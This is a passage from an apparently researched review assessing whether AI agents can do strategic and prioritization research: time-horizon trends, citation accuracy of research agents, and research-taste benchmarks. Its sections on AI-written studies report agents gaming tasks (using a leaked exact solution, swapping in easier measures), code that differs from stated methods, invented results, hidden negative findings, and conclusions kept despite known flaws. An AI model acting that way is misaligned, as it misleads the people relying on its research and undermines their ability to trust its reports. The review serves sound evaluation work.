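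The work-week figure fits this path, but so would almost any figure, because the interval for Opus 4.6 already included 40 hours. It is also a round number for a group of models, so the funder can't infer much from the difference between 30 and 50 hours.

Cotra's forecasts suggest how surprising the figure is. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. A work week is at the high end of the January forecast and well below the March one, although the new tasks may not be similar enough to the old ones for a fair comparison.

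The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the seven months that METR reported in 2025, but much of the difference comes from the choice of starting year. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new figure is between the last two, so it suggests that recent fast growth has continued, but it doesn't show that growth is still accelerating.

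Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on three measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

### Is human time a good guide to difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty based on which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve to see how difficulty changed with the time humans took.

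The curve was close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the table, the jump from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet spans this range, so it probably exaggerates how much the models improved in those two years.

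The new curve predicted success better than METR's formula on tasks left out of the fitting. It mostly changed the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agreed for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's chart.

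They also point out that the pattern may not continue on longer tasks, which is more worrying for the new figures. Doubling a task from 30 hours to 60 may not add the same difficulty as doubling it from one hour to two. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond a day, a small improvement in the models would produce a huge jump in the horizon. If difficulty rises steeply, real progress would barely increase the horizon.

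The human times are also inexact. METR used expert judgment to estimate them for 29% of the 228 tasks, because too few people succeeded or there was no valid timing. The problem was worst for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that it expected to take eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in human times made the intervals around horizons 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which could turn 40 hours into 17 or 92. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too, so the doubling time stays the same.

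METR's method also ignores failed human attempts. Suppose three engineers finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six. METR would record two hours, even though the task might take a typical engineer longer. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raises horizons by 28–47%, so ignoring them makes the agents look worse than they are. METR's use of people who don't know the project has the opposite effect, because they take longer than an insider would.

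METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. If the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the chart would show recent models' horizons at half their correct length, and so would be missing one doubling.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task set in January, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a bigger change than in any of ErnestScribbler's variations. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The November update changed the set again, more drastically, so part of any difference between the old and new trends may come from the tasks.

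*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of math puzzles, makes a related argument. The curve is a convenient way to summarize results on one benchmark, and the horizon is not a fixed property of the model because it depends on which people and tasks the tester chose.

### Shorter horizons in everyday work

METR's older tasks are much tidier than most jobs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR rated its tasks on 16 factors that make work messy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The tasks have a clear scope, need little outside context, and are scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it.

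OpenAI and Google have both published data on how well their models do on internal work. Naam (2026) compares these results with an estimate of what METR's chart would show in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For the best model as of September 1, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios were smaller, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, when Naam compared each company's data with estimates for the same models.

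Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks. METR did not measure it, and it looks high. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons holds, a work-week horizon at 50% means about seven hours at 80%, which is still 35 times as long as 12 minutes. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, and that people disagree about what the gap means.

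Part of it may come from tasks that no one could have done, an objection that Naam also discusses. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks. The agent in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two. If 15% of its tasks at every length were impossible, for instance because the employee forgot to attach a file, it would need a 94% success rate on the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop to 30 minutes, but its 50% horizon only to 5.6 hours. So an agent can have a very short 80% horizon at work and still often complete long tasks. For someone who has to rely on the results, though, it makes little difference whether an agent failed because the task was too long or because the instructions were incomplete.

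Other evidence suggests the gap is real. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Agents can do very long projects if the specification is precise enough. By March 2026, according to Cotra, they had built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but Cotra estimated that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such tasks, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. How precisely someone can describe the goal seems to matter at least as much as how long the work takes.

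### From software to strategic research

It would be hard even to define a time horizon for strategic research. METR measures how long a person takes to produce a solution that passes, but a report on whether to fund Project A or B has no such test to pass. One expert might write it in a week and another in a year, and both could reasonably call it finished. Without an agreed standard of success, neither the human completion time nor the AI's success rate can be measured.

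The time a task takes a person might also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI in this kind of research. Nguyen and Fithian mention two earlier studies that found a weak relationship between the two outside software, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In the funder's case, an agent might finish a literature review that would take a person three months, then fail at something an experienced colleague would do in ten minutes, such as noticing that the review answers the wrong question.

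Tests help an agent correct itself during a project, as well as providing a score at the end. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step project right 98% of the time, the chance that all 50 are right is 36%. If tests catch nine out of ten mistakes and the agent fixes those, the chance rises to about 90%. A programmer who misreads a date format will probably see an error message within minutes. But if an analyst misreads a study and puts the chance of a pandemic at 2% when the study supports 3%, the rest of the report will still look fine.

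The question can also change midway, for example if another foundation announces in the fourth month that it will fund Project B. METR's older tasks have a fixed goal, so an agent that never reconsiders the assignment can still get full marks. The update added a few tasks that need more judgment, such as designing new tests for AI, and models did worse on those than on coding.

The best reason to expect long software horizons to carry over is that very long projects may be collections of shorter ones. Cotra points out that a team can divide up a month-long project, even though several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug. If all long projects could be divided this way, agents that could reliably handle 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit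 from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't require that understanding might itself take two months.

Strategic research is probably harder to divide among agents than software. One agent could study outbreaks, another could study laboratory accidents and a third could estimate the cost of Project B, but their findings affect one another. If most of the risk turns out to come from laboratories, the agent studying Project B has to start again with different questions. Software teams face similar problems, but they can agree in advance on how the parts should fit together and test whether they do.

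The ability to carry out long projects is more relevant to the parts of the work that resemble writing software. An agent could build a model that calculates the lives saved by each project, connect it to the underlying data, and update every result when the chance of a pandemic changes from 2% to 3%. This might save the funder's analyst weeks, and a second program could check the calculations.

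## Do AI-written research reports and studies hold up?

AI-written research reports and studies usually aren't reliable enough to use without an expert's check. Research agents can read dozens of sources in minutes and turn them into a clear report, but the cited sources often don't support its claims. In longer studies, agents do the technical work competently but tend to settle for a weak method, and they often report a conclusion even after finding a serious flaw in it.

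A deep research agent searches the web in many steps and writes a long report with citations. The funder in the earlier example might ask an agent how much Project B would reduce the risk of a pandemic. The agent would have to decide exactly what to estimate, find and choose sources, extract figures, combine them into an estimate, write the report and check it. Most tests of these steps use general topics, finance or scientific research, so they give only indirect evidence of how well an agent would compare charitable projects.

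### Framing the question

Agents are good at proposing reasonable approaches to a question but bad at staying with the best ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public, so it could not look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. Its first hypotheses were similar to those of the human researchers. But both times it abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours, after tests too small to show whether the ideas worked. In one case it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

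Agents also replace hard questions with easier ones. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 100 research tasks, most drawn from recent papers. An AI judge then compared each agent's report with its code, data and logs, looking for 45 kinds of failure. In 68% of the 800 runs, the agent replaced the measure the task required with an easier one. In the funder's case, an agent might estimate how many laboratories Project B would inspect instead of how many deaths it would prevent.

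### Finding and choosing sources

Search is one of the agents' strengths. The authors who reviewed the agent's work for Kirgis and colleagues were impressed by its literature reviews, although its final papers cited far fewer works than the authors' own papers did (36 versus 69, and 16 versus 52).

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a subject an agent's report covers. It starts from a Wikipedia article, follows links for up to three steps, and turns each connection between two articles into a criterion that a report either meets or doesn't. A typical task has about 300 criteria, which the agents can't see. Reports are scored on breadth, which is how many of the main directions they cover, and depth, which is how far they follow a chain of related facts. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so a report can't make up for very narrow coverage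 with great depth. Claude Opus 5 did best of 16 agents, with 53% for breadth, 62% for depth and 57% overall.

This doesn't mean that Opus 5 missed 43% of what mattered, since a good analyst would leave out much of what Wikipedia links to. No human expert took the test for comparison. The test may also favor agents that read Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max scored 37% with its own web search but 48% when limited to a copy of Wikipedia.

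Much less is known about how well agents choose between good and bad sources. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) points out that a page can support a statement without being authoritative or even true. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the relevant passage and the reliability of the source. An agent could therefore get full marks for a citation that accurately quotes Project B's own website on how much good the project does. Agents can also select evidence for one side. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit et al., 2026) found that agents' answers to debated questions were highly one-sided.

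### Do the sources support the claims?

A link to a relevant page is weak evidence that a claim is right. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program downloaded the page cited for each sentence, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 77%, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

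More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Wang and colleagues found that the models that read the most pages improved their forecasts the most. Extra reading may therefore improve an agent's conclusion while making its facts harder to trace to their sources.

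The test probably exaggerates the problem. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any of the agent's own conclusions. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page didn't mention it, so many of the unsupported claims may be true.

Other tests give quite different figures. Venkit et al. found citation accuracy of 40–80%. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, uses requests from real users. D3, a Harvard institute, reports that experts wrote and checked an average of 39 criteria for each request. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the best system on DRACO scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, its two weakest areas. It also cites Du and colleagues, who found citation accuracy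 of 78–94% in 2025. The older systems they tested did better, so the results evidently depend heavily on the questions and on what a tester counts as support.

### From figures to an estimate

AI agents sometimes make errors when they copy facts from good sources. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment research, found that readers could not verify 10–20% of the claims in AI reports using the reports' citations. One report said that the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as November 3. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a page that never existed.

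These errors compound in a cost-effectiveness model, which multiplies many figures together. Some errors matter far more than others. A wrong closing date would hardly affect the funder's decision, but if an agent mistook the chance of a pandemic per decade for the chance per year, Project B would look about ten times as valuable as it is.

Agents can also make mistakes when they build the model. Fei and colleagues found that in 72% of runs, the agent's code did something different from the method in its report, and in 39% the agent reasoned backward from the conclusion it meant to reach. In one task, an agent had to learn from data how to solve a set of equations. The instructions mentioned the exact solution to one of them, so the agent submitted that solution without reading the data and got a nearly perfect score. An agent building a cost-effectiveness model can take a similar shortcut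 if it has seen a published estimate, by adjusting its assumptions until it gets the same answer.

The closest large test to the funder's problem is the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich. Agents use public data to estimate the effects of real policies and write up the results as economics papers. An AI judge compares pairs of papers, including some written by people, and each paper gets an Elo rating, as chess players do. As of April 2026, the 981 AI papers averaged 1263 and the 41 human papers averaged 1743 (Zampa 2026, *Following the Crowd*). By the usual Elo formula, a paper with the average human rating would beat one with the average AI rating about 94% of the time. The comparison is demanding because the human papers came from top economics journals. The judge may also have seen some of them in training.

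Even a flawless model of Project B would depend on a guess about how much of the risk the project would remove. A spreadsheet full of accurate citations can make that guess look better supported than it is.

### Writing and checking

On DRACO, AI systems had improved most in presentation. Longer technical papers are harder for them. A reviewer for Kirgis and colleagues called one of the agent's papers "dense and heavily hedged", even after the researchers had asked the agent to make it easier to read. Both of its papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which the agent had been told to respect.

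Agents often notice their own mistakes but don't correct them. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent identified a critical flaw in its work and still reported the same conclusion. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in this group of failures because these are harder to identify, though the judge agreed fairly well with human experts on the 50 runs that both had labeled. They didn't check how often human researchers notice a critical flaw and keep their conclusion.

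Kirgis and colleagues saw similar behavior in an agent that sent its drafts to AI reviewers. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. In response, the agent mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims, although it needed better data or a new method. It may also have had trouble telling which objections mattered, because the reviews listed the most serious ones among many minor ones.

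AI can be a useful critic when people decide what to do about its objections. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), an account of an event at a nonprofit AI institute, describes a researcher who had an AI system test the algorithms in his own published papers. The system reported an error in one of them. He investigated, concluded that the system was right, and asked the journal to retract the paper. A charity could similarly use a model to look for flaws in its cost-effectiveness estimates. The charity could quickly confirm an error in a formula, but it would need an expert to judge an objection to a project's assumed effect, especially since models tend to accept weak objections.

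### Invented results and missed errors

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews automated research through June 2026. It concludes that even leading models still fabricate results, miss hidden errors and can't reliably judge whether an idea is new. The models do best on structured tasks with clear sources and a way to check the answer.

Kong and colleagues are most concerned about errors that pass from one stage to the next. Faulty code can run without an error message and produce a misleading number, which a well-written paper then presents as a finding. In one older test of research programming, the best model solved 37% of the tasks, and 59% of the errors came from code that ran but did the wrong thing. AI reviewers may not catch such problems, because they tend to give higher scores than human reviewers and sometimes approve papers that people have rejected. Human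 reviewers miss errors too, and leading conferences have accepted peer-reviewed papers with citations to work that doesn't exist.

Some of the evidence in the review dates from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models now seem to invent results only rarely. Fei and colleagues found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, 3 of 100 with Claude Sonnet 5, and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7 Max. Unsupported claims, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the method, were about equally common in all eight agents. A funder who uses a leading model therefore has more reason to worry about conclusions the data don't justify than about made-up data.

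### Four attempts at autonomous papers

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI produce a machine learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and evaluated the results. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. People consulted experts about the ideas and chose which four to pursue.

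Three of the four attempts failed, one while the agents were running the experiments and two when the results came in. The fourth produced a paper on why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules can fail. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra had helped edit the paper, partly to tone down its claims.

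They identified six recurring failures, most of which researchers have since seen in newer models.

| Failure | Example from the four attempts | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back on habits from training | Using outdated software commands despite instructions | No direct test |
| Drifting to an easier method | Switching to a simpler design when a long training run stalled | Code that differs from the stated method in 72% of runs (Fei and colleagues) |
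| Losing track of earlier decisions | Making up new settings instead of using the planned ones | Ignoring rules on exploration time and paper length (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| Declaring success too soon | Calling a paper the "first ever" in its field | Exaggerating results or hiding negative ones in 78% of runs (Fei and colleagues) |
| Too little knowledge of the field | Testing an idea against a baseline that performed 95% below its normal level | Choosing small or artificial datasets, despite good literature reviews (Kirgis and colleagues) |
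| Poor scientific taste | Relying on a single run of an experiment with random variation | Concluding from a few failed ideas that no solution exists (Kirgis and colleagues) |

Four attempts are too few to show how common each failure is, and Trehan and Chopra did not count the failures. They also used models from 2025. Kirgis and colleagues' study is a better guide to newer models because the agent had far more time and money, and its reviewers had spent months on the same questions. The reviewers scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

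Although its papers were weak, the agent ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem by itself. It finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the weak papers. The researchers read its code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, which contrasts with the 78% in the table. One possible reason is that its AI reviewers kept pushing it to weaken its claims.

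Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the new versions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both models have since been surpassed, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer ones.

### Why neglected subjects are harder

Zampa also tested whether agents write better papers on subjects that economists have already studied heavily. A program converted each paper's abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found the 100 most similar among about 1.7 million economics abstracts. A paper scored high on literature density if those 100 were very similar to it.

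AI papers that were one standard deviation denser were rated 45 Elo points higher on average (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). That lead would give a paper about a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one, up from 50%. Among human papers, the difference was only 11 points and could easily be due to chance (−34 to 56).

The comparison with people is weak because it includes only 41 human papers. The confidence interval for those papers includes 45, so density may help people just as much as it helps AI. The AI judge may also prefer familiar topics, whether a person or an AI writes about them. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive.

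If the effect is real, it is bad news for prioritization research, which often looks for problems that few people work on. Such problems tend to have few studies, so agents would do worst where a good new report would be most valuable. The effect could also bias comparisons between causes. An agent might draw on hundreds of studies to write a convincing report on Project A, but have only a handful of papers and its own guesses for Project B. A funder who read both reports might conclude that A was the better project just because its report was better.

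### What large teams of agents can do

In contrast to these failures, about 10,000 OpenAI agents succeeded in solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Their result could be checked because they produced a formal proof, which a computer program can verify line by line. Mathematicians therefore did not have to rely on the agents' own account of whether the proof worked.

A reliable check also makes it worthwhile to run thousands of attempts that will mostly fail. Suppose a team makes 10,000 attempts at a problem and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. About ten will be right, and a perfect checker will find them. A reviewer that accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones will approve about 100 wrong attempts along with the ten right ones. In the philosophy test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted about 47% of the counterexamples that an expert rejected. At that rate,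 the reviewer would approve about 4,700 wrong attempts.

Teams of AI agents often lack a perfect checker, even in theoretical research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents chose their own problems in several theoretical fields and wrote proofs, code and draft papers. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified some of the claims. For the rest, the researchers relied on reviews by fresh agents and human reviews that were still incomplete.

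If the funder asked 10,000 agents about Project B, their reports would differ mostly because the agents disagreed about how much of the pandemic risk the project would remove. The funder could not use Lean to find out which agent was right.

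## Can AI tell which questions and options deserve attention?

AI can often pick well from options that someone else has drawn up, at least when the results arrive within days or weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 now chooses machine learning experiments more efficiently than human experts, and in late 2025 several models ranked new products better than three investors did. There is much less evidence on whether AI can tell which questions are worth asking, but it suggests that models still do this worse than experienced researchers.

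The funder may be wrong to order 10,000 reports on Project B at all. Another foundation's plan to pay for B could matter more than a better estimate of the risk, and somebody has to notice when it does.

### Two kinds of research taste

*TastyBench*, a December 2025 attempt to measure research taste in language models, divides this ability to pick worthwhile questions and experiments into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is the ability to choose which problem to work on, and tactical taste is the ability to choose how to approach it. The funder's analyst uses strategic taste to decide whether to study laboratory accidents, natural outbreaks or the plans of other foundations. After choosing laboratory accidents, the analyst uses tactical taste to decide whether to interview safety officers or collect accident reports.

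An analyst with only tactical taste might produce an excellent study that is irrelevant to the funder's decision. Prioritization research therefore depends mostly on strategic taste, but the best measurements so far are of tactical taste.

There are three main ways to measure taste. One is to give two researchers the same problem and budget and see who makes more progress. This rewards real results, but it requires a way to score progress, and the tester chooses the problem instead of the researchers.

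A tester can instead check whether a model prefers the same research proposals as experts do. This works even for questions that take decades to answer, because nobody has to wait for an outcome. But, as with the ratings of philosophical arguments, a model loses points for spotting something the experts have missed.

The remaining option is to compare a model's choices with what later happened. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that only time and real-world impact can show how good a research idea was, since even peer review is often a poor guide. But later events provide evidence only about ideas that people tried. If nobody funds a research direction, choosing it will look like a mistake even if it would have been the most valuable one. This makes the method seriously flawed for a funder looking for neglected problems.

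### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models machine learning problems, let them decide which experiments to run, and measured their results per unit of computing. In a sample problem that they published but did not use, the researcher must pick training text for a small language model that has to work in nine languages. The researcher can use about a tenth of a huge pool of unfiltered web pages. The pool contains over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu, but both languages count equally in the score. One sensible first experiment is to give every language the same share of unfiltered text, as a baseline for later experiments.

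The model being tested describes an experiment, a coding agent writes and runs the code and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next. The coding agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in every attempt, including those by human experts, so neither the models nor the experts could win by being better at programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, within five days.

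The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours, it is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as they did in 40, though the interval is consistent with anything from 9 to 35 hours. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the results differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes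 the result.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Cheating is unlikely to explain these results, because an AI auditor checked for submissions that broke the rules to score higher and flagged none of the leading models' official submissions.

However, a model does not count as more efficient for exceeding the expert's best score. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores instead, they found much slower progress. Final scores matter more to someone who wants the best answer and can wait for it.

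The experts were also better at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied across repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also combined several changes in one experiment, which made it less likely to abandon an idea partway through.

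None of the models came up with anything fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 official submissions with the existing literature, and it found no major component that was new. But the experts' submissions had none either. About 20% of them followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The tasks may not leave enough time for invention, so they are weak evidence on whether models are less inventive than people.

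### Working without a score

The researchers in TasteVal could check their progress against a score after every experiment, which the funder cannot do with Project B. To see how much models depend on this score, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the tasks and did not reveal how it worked. Claude Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

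With only four tasks, drops of this size could be due to chance. The experts could also see their scores throughout, and they might have lost just as much without them. If Opus 5.5 lost half its efficiency too, it would still be about level with experts who could see their scores.

Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often used public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but scores on that data were often a poor guide to the real score. Prioritization researchers also have to choose their own measures of progress, and a poor choice can misdirect months of work.

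Good taste also includes predicting how a study will turn out, because a study with an obvious result is not worth paying for. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Simply repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation keeps any method from getting below about 0.21. Models have gotten roughly halfway from the first figure to the second. A funder could use such predictions to skip studies that are unlikely to change a decision. But the models in this test could see the results of at least two earlier experiments on the same problem, and the funder has no earlier versions of Project B to learn from.

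### Designing new tests

TasteVal supplies both the problem and the score, but someone designing a new test has to come up with both. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A useful design has to measure something important that existing tests miss, so the task is a small prioritization problem.

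METR's staff did not consider any of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. METR itself is a little more favorable, describing newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Both statements could be true if a design can meet the bar by being competent, even if METR would not use it.

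Opus 5.5 therefore beats the best of several experts when somebody gives it a problem and a way to score solutions, but is borderline when it has to come up with both itself. Part of the difference may come from the judges. METR's researchers design such tests for a living, so they have probably already considered the obvious ideas, and they know which gaps their organization wants to fill. A model may have proposed something that another group would have found useful.

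Models can also have good ideas and still lack taste. For example, the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up its most ambitious goals too early. New ideas often do badly at first, and even people find it difficult to decide how long to persist with them.

Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but the funder can't use two verbal ratings to estimate how long models will take to produce designs that METR wants to use.

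### Agreeing with experts about what to fund

Anthropic has tested taste by having models make something close to a grantmaker's decision. Its benchmark, TASTE (AI Safety Taste Evaluation), contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers decided which proposal in each pair was better, and a model gets a point when it picks the same one.

Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The models did worse than the researchers. But with only 92 pairs, chance could move a score of 77% by about 9 points in either direction, so the test can detect large differences in taste but not small ones.

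In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader raised a more basic problem. The researchers had revised their ratings after discussing them, but the models had no such opportunity. Before these discussions, the researchers had agreed no more than they would have by chance. The person who replied confirmed both points, but argued that raising the models' reasoning settings is a more principled way to give them extra thinking time.

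The researchers' lack of initial agreement matters more than whether the comparison was fair. The experts who graded philosophical arguments for Cooper and colleagues gave similar ratings before any discussion. If experienced researchers can't do the same for research proposals, one person's opinion is weak evidence of a proposal's value, and a model that disagrees with that person may not be wrong. Discussion may have helped the researchers notice what they had missed, but it may also have led them to adopt the views of the most confident person in the group.

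Anthropic dealt with disagreement by looking for cases where people agree. This makes the answers more reliable, but it leaves out the choices that informed people still disagree about. Such a benchmark would probably not include the choice between preventing pandemics and improving the lives of hens.

### Picking directions that later took off

Another way to avoid relying on experts' opinions is to look at citations. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which presents results from the TastyBench project, ranked 200 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations. It tested whether models could tell in advance which approaches would prove useful, and found that they weren't superhuman at this. By the project's own account, though, the measure favors technical improvements that other researchers can quickly use. A paper that convinced people to abandon a popular but useless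 line of research might get few citations.

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of research judgment, with 500 tasks about four fast-moving areas of AI, including agents and image generation. In some tasks, a model predicts which research direction will gain momentum or identifies the problem holding a field back. In others, it ranks possible projects for a research team or chooses where to publish one. The model can consult only papers from before a cutoff date in late 2025, and the correct answers come from what researchers published afterwards.

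Tian and colleagues tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They ran each model alone and within three research agents that could search the older papers. The agents' answers were more persuasive than those of the models alone, but only slightly better at picking the right direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with later developments averaged 0.62 for the models alone and 0.64 for the agents. On a separate persuasiveness scale based on human ratings, the models alone scored 0.60 and the agents 0.65.

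In one task, an agent had to rank several research options. It put tests for AI systems with a physical or simulated body last because the tools were still immature. The reference answer put the same option first because of that same gap, since the lack of good tests was holding the field back. The agent's answer scored 0.89 for support from the older papers but only 0.20 for agreement with the reference ranking.

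When few people work on a cause and its methods are poor, prioritization researchers often have to judge whether it is too early to make progress or whether an extra dollar would go unusually far. An AI agent can cite every relevant paper and still get this judgment wrong.

Agents did somewhat better when they had to check their reasoning before answering. For example, before naming the main obstacle in a field, they had to separate the failures researchers had observed from the underlying causes. Such checks raised agreement with later developments by 0.028 (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.040), with the largest gains for answers that had been furthest off. A funder could easily ask for the same kind of check.

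Most of the benchmark's tasks look three or six months ahead, which is long enough to see what researchers took up but not whether it was worth doing. Language models drafted the tasks and reference answers, and experts reviewed them, so the answers partly reflect opinions about what the later papers meant. Tian and colleagues compared the AI systems with one another but not with human researchers, so it is unclear whether 0.64 is a good score. They also write that the benchmark is not meant for automating decisions about funding or research priorities.

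### Ranking new ventures

AI beat people most clearly in a business test. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that inventors hope to make. The projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the results. The models and people saw the same 500-word summaries, which left out the projects' names and any sign of how well they were doing.

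Each model compared the 30 projects two at a time. It judged all 435 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, making 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. They also recruited 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and combined their judgments in the same way. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

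The table compares each forecaster's ranking with the actual one. A perfect match would have a correlation of 1.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
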